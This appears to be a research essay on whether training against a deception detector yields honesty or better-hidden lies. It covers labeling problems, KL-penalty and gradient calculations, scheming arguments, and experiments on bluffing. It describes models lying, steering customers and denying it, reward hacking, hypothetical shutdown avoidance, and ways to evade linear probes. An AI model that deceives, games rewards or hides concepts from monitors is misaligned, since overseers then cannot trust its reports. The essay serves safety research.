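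To count a detector's misses, researchers need another way to tell which unflagged answers were deceptive. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and the labeling method finds 60 of them. If the detector flags 57 of those 60 but only 10 of the other 40, its measured true positive rate is 95%, while its real rate is 67%. The unlabeled lies matter most here because training favors whatever deception the detector misses, and nobody has measured how much it misses in total.

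Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Their main concern is strategic deception, which they distinguish from a trained reflex. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the model would have done in other circumstances. This distinction matters less for a penalty in training, because a reflexive false report also misleads the programmer. The other difficulties they describe affect any deception detector.

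Role-play can make it unclear whether a detector has missed a lie. In a common test, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was well, but added stage directions about its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. If a detector doesn't flag this response, it may have missed a lie or correctly recognized a story.

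A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to that identity under questioning and was hard to persuade otherwise. They think Gemini believed it was Qwen, in which case its claim was false but not a lie.

Researchers can label a response deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intent to deceive, but labels that rely on such statements count every unstated deception as honest. A detector that recognized only stated deception would then get a perfect score. Cooney and colleagues call the underlying problem circular, because to prove that a model is lying, researchers must show what it really believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that are detectable in at least one setting.

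The models they trained to lie show how this affects the results. One believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about the user into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The team kept only lies that the model's reasoning revealed, so a judge reading that reasoning could be expected to do best, and it did, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

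Sometimes it is unclear even in principle whether the detector has missed anything. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free customers, it behaved like the original model. Their probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers, but 2% of its denials to free customers. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts with free customers may believe it has no such goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials. But an auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would see almost no flags, even though the model steers enterprise customers to Bird Labs.

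## How the starting model and the training method break the tie

When an honest report and a concealed lie earn the same reward, the starting model and the training method determine which one training favors. If the developer uses a KL penalty, we can calculate the result exactly.

### The odds under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty aims for the policy with the highest value of expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model). Take a single prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to an answer y, π₀(y) the reference model's probability for the same answer, and R(y) its reward. Adding a little probability to y changes the objective at the rate

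R(y) − β × [log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1]

At the best policy this rate is the same for every answer. If it weren't, moving probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate would still improve the total. So log(π(y) / π₀(y)) must equal R(y)/β plus a constant, which means that

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full proof. Belrose and Pope suggest reading such training as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which answers to give.

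Dividing the formula for a concealed lie by the formula for an honest report removes Z and leaves

odds of concealed deception = odds in the reference model × exp(g/β)

If the lie brings no gain, the last factor is 1. A reference model that writes 99 honest reports for every concealed lie then leads to a policy that does the same, whatever the value of β. If the lie gains g = 0.5, the result depends heavily on β:

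| β | exp(g/β) | Odds under the best policy | Share of concealed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 36 to 1 for honesty | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 8 to 1 for honesty | 11% |
| 0.109 | 99 | Even | 50% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 222 to 1 for deception | 99.6% |

The odds are even when β equals g divided by the natural logarithm of 99. Because of the logarithm, an honest starting model gives limited protection. If the reference model told one concealed lie in a billion reports instead of one in a hundred, the break-even β would only fall from 0.109 to 0.024. In the earlier example, false positives also reduce the average reward for honesty by 0.06, which multiplies the odds of deception by another 3.3 at β = 0.05.

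The formula also shows that penalizing detected lies works well when most of the reference model's lies are open. Suppose the reference model is honest in 90% of its reports, lies openly in 9% and lies in a concealed way in 1%. With no gain from lying, λ = 3 and β = 0.5, open deception falls to about 0.02% of reports, and honesty and concealment split the freed probability in their original ratio of 90 to 1. Total deception drops from 10% to about 1.1%, even though the penalty does not favor honesty over concealment.

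Such averages can hide large differences between prompts. A model that lies one time in a hundred overall might lie half the time on one prompt in fifty and never on the others. On the prompts where it does lie, lying and honesty start out equally likely, so any gain from lying makes it more likely than honesty. With g = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the model would lie on 73% of its attempts at those prompts.

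*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result by following training over time with rewards that contain errors. Without a KL penalty, bad answers either vanish or take over completely. With any β above zero, their share settles in between, though it may settle very close to 100% if β is tiny. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pull toward a single outcome to maximizing expected reward. A KL penalty opposes that pull without removing its cause. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy produces it, so that each outcome's frequency becomes proportional to its reward. This preserves variety even when some outcomes are unwanted. If the two possible outcomes are an honest report and a concealed lie, each with a reward of 1, the method on its own would raise the lie from 1% of reports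 to 50%.

These results describe the endpoint of training run to completion. Real runs stop earlier, and standard GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so a given β offsets a different gain than it does in the formula. Cundy and Gleave's experiments do support the direction of the effect, since a sufficiently strong KL penalty led to honest models.

### Simplicity and speed

Some developers train without a KL penalty, and a very small β does little to keep an honest starting model honest. In either case, the outcome depends on other inductive biases, meaning anything else that leads training to one policy over another that earns the same reward. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) gives the example of a network trained to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Color and shape predict the label equally well, but swapping the colors in testing shows that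 the network consistently learns to go by color.

Hubinger writes about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can survive and pursue some other goal later. An assistant that oversells its work to please a grader has no such plan. Hubinger borrows Cotra's analogy of a child who has to hire someone to run an inherited company. In that analogy, the assistant resembles a sycophantic candidate rather than a scheming one. Both kinds of model may tell concealed lies, but an argument about schemers doesn't automatically apply to sycophants.

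The argument from simplicity divides a capable model into its knowledge of the world, its procedure for making plans, and its goal. Hubinger assumes that all models that do well on hard tasks need about the same knowledge and planning procedure, and so compares only their goals. A model whose goal is exactly what its developers want must store all of that in its weights. A model whose goal is to do whatever the developers intend needs only a pointer to their intentions, but the pointer has to be precise. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, which fails if the first thing it sees is a person. A deceptive model's goal can be simpler, because it can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and work out from its knowledge of training how to behave for now. This advantage grows as the developers' wishes become more complicated.

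The argument has a weakness, at least when applied to test reports, because honesty is much simpler to specify than everything a developer wants. "Report what the tests showed" is a short rule, and a strategic liar needs to know both what the tests showed and what to say instead. Belrose and Pope object to the argument's use of simplicity. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely things, then calling deception simpler just restates that it is more likely. They also argue that similar reasoning leads to a false conclusion. It would favor a network that has only memorized its training examples and gives the same answer to every new problem, because that behavior is very simple, but training rarely produces such a network.

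But honesty may not be a short rule for a model that uses unfamiliar concepts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, centers on this problem. It considers training a "reporter" to answer questions about what an AI knows, using only cases in which people can check the answers. A *direct translator* puts what the AI knows into words, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe from the same evidence. They give the same answers when people judge correctly, so they tie in training, but they differ when the evidence would fool a person. Translation gets more complicated as the AI's concepts become less like human ones, whereas the simulator needs only a model of people. A preference for simplicity could therefore favor the translator in a modest system and the simulator in a very advanced one.

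A deceptive habit can be a simpler rule than either honesty or strategic lying, if its usual wording happens to escape the detector. An assistant that always writes "all tests pass", for example, doesn't need to represent the test results.

Speed may favor honesty, because scheming requires extra reasoning. Karnofsky and Hubinger both make this point, but Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on it, because forcing models to compute as little as possible seems to make them worse. In one set of language models trained to translate, the smallest models that fit their training data almost perfectly made the most errors on new text. Claiming success out of habit is also fast, and honest reporting can take longer because the assistant has to run the tests and read the output.

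It is also unclear how a preference for speed would affect training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, treats motivations as patterns that gain influence when the behavior they cause earns reward. A commenter pointed out that slowness should matter only if it lowers the reward. The essay's author replied that a network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can perform in sequence, and that gradient descent may favor short chains of steps within that limit. Written reasoning loosens the limit because the model can spread a long argument over many words.

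According to the essay, several different motivations could earn the maximum reward in training. A model might seek reward for its own sake, scheme toward a distant goal, or have a patchwork of narrow habits that cover the training tasks. Simplicity favors the first two, since one goal covers every situation, while speed favors the patchwork. The motivation the developers intended usually earns less than the maximum because the reward is flawed, which is the case where g is above zero.

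Neither Hubinger nor Belrose and Pope measured whether honest models are simpler or faster than deceptive models that earn the same reward. Their evidence comes from tasks involving colored shapes, translation and arithmetic, none of which involve lying. It shows that inductive biases exist and can be strong, but not whether they favor honesty or deception.

### The counting argument

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) contains the version of the counting argument that Belrose and Pope attack. In that version, a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, but a schemer can earn it with almost any long-term goal. There should therefore be more possible schemers than non-schemers that earn a high reward, which makes training more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model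 to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope answer both versions by pointing to the networks that learned addition even though there were enormously many ways to fail. They also reject the idea that a model has a slot that training fills with one goal from a long list. They think the model learns many responses to particular situations, and that a "goal" is our summary of the resulting behavior, so there is no list of goals to count. They put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

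An old puzzle about circles shows that a probability can depend on how the random choice is made. A random line across a circle has a 1/3 chance of being longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random distance along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) argues that "a random goal" for an AI is just as undefined as "a random line" until we know the process that picks it. In the discussion that followed, a critic replied that friendly goals would take up only a tiny share of almost any space we might choose. The author answered that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would not give it legs, yet evolution regularly produces legs.

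The counting argument is best defended without equal weights. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing. A short specification leaves the rest of the program free to vary, so more programs satisfy it. With that weighting, we should expect networks to learn addition because the general rule is simpler than a table of exceptions, so the parallel case no longer refutes the argument. But another commenter asked what counting still contributes once the weights determine the conclusion. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly all possible values for its probability of heads are wrong, yet we can be quite confident that the right one is near 0.6.

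With a KL penalty, each response's weight is the probability the reference model gives it. If the reference model gives each of ten wordings of a concealed lie a probability of 0.1%, their combined weight is 1%. Adding a thousand wordings that it would almost never produce barely changes that total.

Belrose and Pope also give reasons to expect honesty. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer must behave very differently in response to a subtle sign that it can get away with something. This tendency should work against a model that lies on only three prompts in 100, if those three look much like the rest, but it doesn't protect against a model that claims success on every prompt.

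In a video game experiment raised in the same discussion, a program trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of the level learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, even though countless other rules also fit the new data. So a little informative data can break a tie in favor of the intended rule. But this worked because the game always registered whether the program had reached the coin, whereas the detector never registers a concealed lie.

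### Whether the path matters

Simplicity, speed and counting are most useful if training runs on the same data end in roughly the same place, but they may not. When researchers fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on identical data, some copies handled new material in the same way and others handled it quite differently. But small networks trained on arithmetic can perform poorly for a long time and still arrive at the exact algorithm, which suggests that the early part of training made no difference. Hubinger leaned slightly toward thinking that the path training takes matters little, but considered both possibilities plausible.

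If the path training takes does matter, the order in which a model learns things could decide whether it becomes deceptive. Hubinger imagines a model that first picks up rough substitutes for what its developers want and then learns how training works. It now understands the developers' wishes better than it acts on them, and gradient descent will favor any change that brings its behavior in line with that understanding. Perfecting the rough goals would take many small corrections, each with less benefit than the last. Turning them into long-term goals might take one small change, after which the model would have its own reasons to do whatever training rewards. Its reward would then be as high as its understanding allowed, and nothing in training would undo the change.

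By the same reasoning, a model that becomes honest early should stay honest. If its goals are already right when it learns about training, deception would not improve its performance, so gradient descent would not favor it. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely for complicated goals but more plausible for simple ones. Honest reporting may well be one of the simpler things developers ask for, so a model could plausibly learn it before it learns much about its detector.

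Hubinger expects that retraining a deceptive model after it is caught will make it better at hiding rather than less deceptive, because replacing its goals would be a large change, while making it a little more cautious about when to deceive would be a small one. But *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a better outcome, in which a model tries some way of cheating early in training, gets caught a few times and stops. It never tries a subtler version, even though it would have received more reward for doing so. On these two accounts, the same penalty could make a model honest if it has not yet learned to hide its deception, but better at hiding if it has.

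Developers could test this on misbehavior that current models already show. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests collecting examples in which a model games its reward, training against varying numbers of them, and checking whether the model also stops gaming the reward in new ways. The model's written reasoning could show whether it has stopped trying to cheat or has only become more cautious about being caught. Some encouraging evidence comes from smaller models in which researchers planted bad behavior that appears only on a cue, since ordinary further training can remove it. But Redwood Research warns that planted behavior may be shallower than behavior a model develops by itself, and treats the effect of training on a few caught cases as an open question.

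### The head start from earlier training

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has learned to imitate an enormous amount of human text, and usually also to act as a helpful assistant. If most of the reports it learned from are accurate, honest reports start out far more probable than concealed lies. This difference matters even without a KL penalty, because reinforcement learning can reward only the answers the model produces.

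*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning to cheat in ways that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. The essay therefore treats reward as one factor alongside the starting point, much as Bayesian inference combines evidence with a prior. It predicts that imitation will count for less as developers apply more reinforcement learning. Similarly, lowering β in the KL formula makes the reward count for more and the reference model for less.

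Developers can also try to increase honesty's head start. One commenter on the essay mentioned that Anthropic has a model generate training text about its own intended character, and that OpenAI teaches its models a written specification of how to behave. The commenter considered this kind of training the most promising approach. It doesn't depend on catching lies, so it can favor honesty even where honesty and undetected deception earn the same reward.

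But earlier training doesn't favor honesty on every prompt. Hubinger notes that a language model may reproduce a common human bug even though it has, in some sense, learned to write the correct code. A developer who used one of Wen and colleagues' RLHF-trained models as the reference would keep the policy close to a model that already misleads its evaluators. How the tie breaks depends on how honest the starting model is on prompts where lying would be rewarded, and its average honesty across ordinary prompts may be a poor guide to that.

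We can infer only so much from good behavior at this stage. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasizes that models that behave almost identically in training can behave radically differently afterwards, depending on their motivations. It also concedes that the original essay neglected how a model's motivations might change once the model reflects on them.

### What concealment costs the model

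Concealment may make a model worse at its task. If hiding a lie lowers the task reward by k, the gain in the KL formula shrinks from g to g − k. In the earlier case, with g = 0.5, β = 0.05 and starting odds of 99 to 1 for honesty, the best policy favored deception by 222 to 1. With k = 0.3, it favors honesty by 1.8 to 1. The reduction doesn't have to cancel the whole gain, because the starting model already favors honesty.

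The size of k depends on the detector's input. Wording that gets past a text detector may lower the grader's score, but a detector that reads activations uses information the grader doesn't receive. Many of these detectors are *linear probes*, which add up the activations with fixed weights and so detect a concept along a single direction. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains, a model can evade such a probe by rotating the concept into another direction or dispersing it. If the later layers adjust, the model can go on using the concept as before, and hiding it has almost no effect on the grader's score.

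A KL penalty can favor concealment over honesty because it measures changes in the probabilities of answers, not changes in activations. Suppose the reference model lies in 10% of its reports, a probe catches all of these lies, and lying brings no gain. The model can escape the penalty for detected lies by becoming honest, but this changes the probabilities and incurs a KL penalty of about 0.05 at β = 0.5. It can also keep lying in 10% of reports while representing the lies in a form that the probe misses, which leaves every probability unchanged and incurs no KL penalty. A developer can prevent this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so that the result depends only on the text, but the probe then reads the copy's representations rather than the policy's.

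People often call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, from July 2026, rejects blanket objections to it. It is more useful to judge the risk by how easily the model could hide the relevant features without impairing its thinking, and how strongly training rewards the behavior that depends on them. Suppose a model has learned to avoid being shut down because staying on helps with almost everything it does. Because the behavior is so useful and a linear probe is easy to evade, training against the probe will probably teach evasion. Training is more likely to work with a detector that reads something the model can't rearrange without thinking less well, especially if the developer uses it early and against a bad habit the model can easily do without.

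The risk also depends on how the detector's score enters training. If the score is part of the loss and gradient descent can adjust the activations that produce it, each step can directly make the lie harder to detect. If the score affects only the reward, the model has to produce a hidden form of the lie before training can reinforce it. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, describes a brain-inspired design that separates a system's beliefs from its desires. The detector reads the beliefs, but the reward updates only the desires, so training doesn't directly alter what the detector reads. Byrnes acknowledges that even this system would learn to repeat a deception that escaped the detector by chance. Ordinary language models lack this separation, and he thinks straightforward training on their internals is almost certainly a very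 bad idea.

*Toy model of activation obfuscation* found that hiding a feature from probes hurt a tiny network's performance on its task more when the probes covered several layers instead of one. If the same holds for large models, a developer could make concealment hurt performance more by probing more of the network, even without a detector that the model cannot evade.

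## How the order of learning decides where training ends

On-policy training can reinforce only the answers that the model produces, so it cannot reinforce a form of concealment that the model never tries, even if that concealment would have received a high reward.

Whether the model tries an undetectable way of wording a lie during training depends on how likely each answer is to use that wording and on how many answers are sampled. A run of 100 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, samples 51,200 answers. If the model uses the wording once in 10,000 answers on average, it should appear about five times, and the chance that it appears at least once is over 99%. If the model uses it once in a million answers, that chance is about 5%.

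These odds change during training because lies that the detector catches only sometimes can lead the model to lies that are harder to catch. A wording that the detector flags half the time loses less reward than one it always flags, so training shifts the model's lies toward it. The model may then begin to produce variants of that wording that are even harder to detect.

A model can also fail to discover good behavior during training. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used GRPO to train models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrow tiles. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two larger models ended with a reward of about 22, whereas completing laps would have earned about 50. They never sampled a policy of completing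 laps, so training could not reinforce it.

Another puzzle is closer to an imperfect detector, because it penalizes a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present. Models of every size learned to take the shortcut, and prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. A small entropy bonus changed nothing, and a larger one made the output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure to explore, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the shortcut scores higher when the supervisor is away.

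### Two tied answers with different starting shares

Even when the model produces both honest reports and concealed lies, the more common of the two can pull ahead. Suppose that a policy has a separate score for each of three answers, and that each answer's probability is proportional to exp(score). This is a *softmax* policy. The plain gradient of the expected reward pushes each score by

probability × (reward − average reward)

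Let the model start with 30% honest reports, 5% concealed deception and 65% open deception, with rewards of 1, 1 and −2. The average reward is 0.30 + 0.05 − 1.30 = −0.95. One step of size 1 then does the following:

| Answer | Starting share | Reward minus average | Push on the score | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30% | 1.95 | +0.585 | 58% |
| Concealed deception | 5% | 1.95 | +0.0975 | 6% |
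| Open deception | 65% | −1.05 | −0.6825 | 36% |

Training reinforces the honest report six times as strongly as the concealed lie, only because the honest report started out six times as common. The odds of the honest report against the concealed lie rise from 6:1 to about 9.8:1.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that this holds generally for small steps. If two options tie for the highest reward and some other option earns less, the ratio of the more common of the two to the rarer keeps growing. They leave open how far it grows, but we can calculate that in this example because the three pushes always add up to zero and the difference between exp(−score) for the two tied answers never changes. When open deception has fallen to 1%, honesty is about 68 times as common as concealed deception. Concealed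 deception is by then down to 1.4%, less than at the start, although it has never earned less than honesty. The ratio grows without limit as open deception disappears.

The plain gradient favors whichever tied answer is ahead, so if we swap the starting shares, concealment ends up ahead by the same margin. A head start can also outweigh a difference in reward for a while. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example where the best of three answers starts at 1% and another starts at 5%, and the best answer becomes rarer before it becomes more common. If those two shares are swapped, the best answer becomes more common from the start.

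A different update, the *natural gradient*, would keep the odds between the two tied answers at 6 to 1. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, not the scores. The push on each score is then no longer multiplied by that answer's probability, so the three scores move by 1, 1 and −2. The two tied answers rise together and end at about 86% and 14% once open deception has gone. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same odds. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects this update to a standard equation of evolutionary game theory, in which each type grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the average.

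The natural gradient is harder to estimate from samples. Each sampled answer's update must be divided by the answer's probability to make up for how seldom rare answers appear, so an answer with a probability of 5% has its update multiplied by 20. In the plain gradient, this correction cancels with the probability factor already in the update. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that it does not cancel in the replicator-style update, which is therefore noisier.

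Sampling also adds randomness to the plain gradient. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) calculate how often a group of answers produces an update without containing a particular rare but rewarded answer. With the starting shares above and eight answers per group, about 63% of groups contain both honest reports and open deception but no concealed lie. The figure is under 4% with 64 answers per group, and 39% with two, because more groups of two have equal rewards and produce no update. Plyusov and colleagues also show that rewarded answers missing from a group can lose probability while the total probability of rewarded answers rises.

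One proposed remedy is to shrink the updates from groups where most answers succeed. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. But if the rare rewarded answer is a concealed lie, the remedy would help preserve it.

Barzdukas and colleagues created a tie of this kind in a real language model. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to imitate a mixture of three policies, each of which answered questions labeled with years up to a cutoff and refused later ones. The cutoffs were 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labeled 2025, on which the 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward. The 2025 policy rose to 81% of answers, which made it at least four times as common as the 2026 policy,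 up from three times in the fine-tuning data.

But the rarer policy survived this. In a second round, on questions labeled 2026, only the third policy earned a reward, and it rose to 96%. A rare habit of concealed lying could likewise survive while it only ties with honesty, then spread if the grader starts to reward it.

The softmax calculations give each answer its own score, but in a real network the answers share weights. Penalizing open lies may therefore make concealed lies less likely too, while rewarding "All tests pass" when it is true may make both kinds of lie more likely. Such effects can overturn the results for both the plain and the natural gradient.

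### A sure payment against a certificate

Bottman and Oblomkov measured such an effect and used it to predict whether training would end in honesty. Their models choose between a verdict that earns a payment b without any check and a verdict that earns r only if it comes with a valid *certificate*, meaning evidence that a program can verify. They used three tasks:

| Task | Unchecked verdict, which pays b | Verdict that pays r if the evidence is valid |
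|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | "The goal follows from the rules", without a valid proof | "It does not follow", with a list of everything that does |
| Python programs | "Correct" | "Buggy", with an input on which the program fails |
| School mathematics | "I don't know" | A numerical answer that matches the reference |

Each unsolvable puzzle in the logic task is a solvable one with one rule changed so that the goal no longer follows from the rules. Half of the programs contain one deliberate error. The verdict given without checking is a bluff when the puzzle is unsolvable or the program is faulty. In the mathematics task, a bluff is a false claim of ignorance.

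Let p be the share of the model's certificates that are valid before training. An honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b, so training should favor honesty when pr/b is above 1. The coding model has p = 0.735 and b = 0.3, so r must be above about 0.41.

This comparison leaves out the pull from the correct programs, on which training rewards the verdict "correct". To include it, let h be the probability that the model says "buggy" about a given program. Only a group with both verdicts can push the model toward one of them, so the average push is proportional to h(1 − h) times the difference in expected reward. Adding up the pushes on all programs gives, for the faulty ones,

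W₁ × (p̃r − b) − s × W₂ × d

and honesty increases when this is positive. Dividing by W₁b turns it into the condition

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W₂ × d) / (W₁ × b)

The terms have these meanings:

- W₁ and W₂ are the sums of h(1 − h) over the faulty and the correct programs. They measure how undecided the model still is about each kind.
- p̃ is the success rate of the certificates, weighted toward programs on which the model still gives both verdicts.
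- d is how much less "buggy" earns than "correct" on a correct program.
- s is how far an update on correct programs moves the verdict on faulty ones, compared with an update on other faulty programs. It is 0 if the model handles the two kinds independently and 1 if it treats them alike.

For the coding model, s was 0.89 and W₂/W₁ was 1.04. On this task d equals b, so κ was about 0.92. The reward for valid certificates therefore had to be nearly twice the value given by the simple comparison for honesty to rise from the first step. But κ shrinks as the model becomes more certain about the correct programs. Once κ is close to zero, the simple comparison applies again, with the model's current success rate in place of the original one.

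### Where the runs ended

Bottman and Oblomkov counted a run as surviving if the model ended up giving the honest verdict on at least 60% of the test items where bluffing was possible, and as collapsed if it ended up doing so on 20% or less. The table lists ratios pr/b at which every run collapsed or every run survived, showing only those closest to the threshold. "Sharpened" models had already trained with a reward that paid only for valid certificates.

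| Task and starting model | p | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | No run collapsed | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Programs, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

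No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, but the prediction is rough because most of these entries come from a single run and the gaps for the two coding models are wide. The prediction also depends on the algorithm, which in these runs was GRPO without division by the group's standard deviation. The researchers calculate that adding the division would lower the threshold to about 0.77 on the two-step puzzles, but they did not train a model that way.

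In two conditions, models survived slightly below 1. To find out why, the researchers compared the checker with a *lottery*, which ignored the certificate and gave a reward of r for the honest verdict with probability p. Both had the same expected reward at the start, but only the checker let the model increase its reward by writing better certificates.

In all four runs with the checker on the two-step puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In all four lottery runs, it ended at 1% or less. With the checker, the success rate on new puzzles had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to at least 1.06. Among the models' attempts in training, the share of valid certificates rose by about 12 percentage points, only about one of which was explained by the models choosing easier puzzles.

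Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. Bluffing crowds out honest attempts as those attempts improve, and honesty recovers if they become good enough before they die out. Near the threshold, the outcome depends on chance. At a ratio of 0.93, two runs looked alike for the first 30 steps, but one ended 76% honest and the other 35%.

The researchers also built a mathematical model of the race and recorded a prediction before running the harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92. They predicted that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs with the checker survived, though they ended between 20% and 47% honest. Honesty in all three lottery runs fell to almost zero.

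### The early dip and the price of paying too much

Above a ratio of 1, honesty can fall sharply before it rises, because κ is largest at the start. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of faulty programs that the coding model called buggy fell from 66% to zero after 30 steps. By step 100 it had recovered to 39% and was still rising. A developer who stopped at step 30 would have concluded that the reward had eliminated the model's honesty. On the two-step puzzles, at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell only from 99% to between 84% and 94%.

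The optimizer, Adam, prolongs the dip in honesty. On the puzzles, the condition for honesty to increase first held between steps 11 and 18, but honesty kept falling until around step 30. For a while the push toward honesty was close to zero, and Adam's updates still followed a running average of earlier gradients.

Without correct programs in the training data, κ is zero. In the one run that left them out, the dip disappeared. The coding model called 92% of faulty programs buggy by step 10 and all of them by step 20. But nothing in that run taught it to recognize correct programs, and by step 30 it called all of those buggy too.

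Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily has a similar effect. The push toward "buggy" on faulty programs carries over to correct ones, where that verdict is false, and above a certain ratio it outweighs what the model learns from the correct programs. The measured couplings put this ceiling at a ratio of about 2.2 for both coding models. At a ratio of 2, the models still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct after 100 steps, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct.

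### Paying generously, then cutting

If practice improves the certificates and the dip fades, a developer can start with a generous ratio and lower it later. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest waiting until the current success rate is high enough for honesty to earn more reward than bluffing at the lower ratio.

The model for two-step puzzles trained at a ratio of 3 for 100 steps, then at a ratio of 0.95, still measured with the original p. It was 89% to 99% honest in every later test, while runs that trained at 0.95 from the start had the deep fall described above. Bluffs returned after the ratio was cut, reaching about 8% of answers on unsolvable puzzles, but most groups that contained both bluffs and honest attempts now favored the honest attempts.

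When the generous phase used the lottery instead, the success rate stayed at 0.76. After the switch to the checker at the lower payment, honesty dropped to 29% and then recovered to 83%. So waiting for the success rate to rise before switching may be stricter than necessary, but it avoided the drop in honesty.

The schedule helped more on the harder puzzles, where the researchers used sharpening as the generous phase. Sharpening raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then cut the reward to a level at which models trained that way from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest. Three runs from the sharpened model never dropped below 67% honest and ended between 78% and 82%. Because all three started from the same model, they provide little evidence of how reliably the first phase works.

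### From certificates to detected deception

In these experiments, bluffing always earned a reward, and honesty earned more only when the model could prove its case. Under a penalty on detected deception, an honest report usually needs no proof and a lie can lose reward, so the thresholds of 1 and 2.2 don't apply.

Rewarding verified honesty could break the tie between honesty and better concealment in some cases. For example, a developer could give extra reward when the assistant names a failing test and a program confirms that it fails. An assistant that falsely claims all tests pass can't earn this reward, even if the lie goes undetected. But this works only for claims that a program can check, and too large a reward might teach the assistant to report failures that don't exist.

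The race seen on the logic puzzles could also occur when training penalizes detected deception, but with deception as the side that improves. As training removes the lies that the detector can catch, the remaining lies can come to earn more reward on average than honesty. If that happens before lying disappears, lying will start to increase again, much as honesty did on the puzzles. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this.

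The influence of training on other prompts should carry over more directly. A coding assistant earns full reward for writing "all tests pass" whenever that is true, and the resulting updates may make it more likely to write the same thing when two tests fail. Early in training, this could temporarily hide the benefit of a penalty that would eventually work.

A fixed detector may also become less reliable even if nobody trains against it. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before training and never used it in the reward. In the ten two-step runs that collapsed, the probe still ranked the logic puzzles well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But its scores had shifted, so at its original threshold it classed 55% to 98% of the unsolvable puzzles as solvable, in agreement with the model's bluffs. A developer who relied on such a probe would have to keep resetting its threshold during training.

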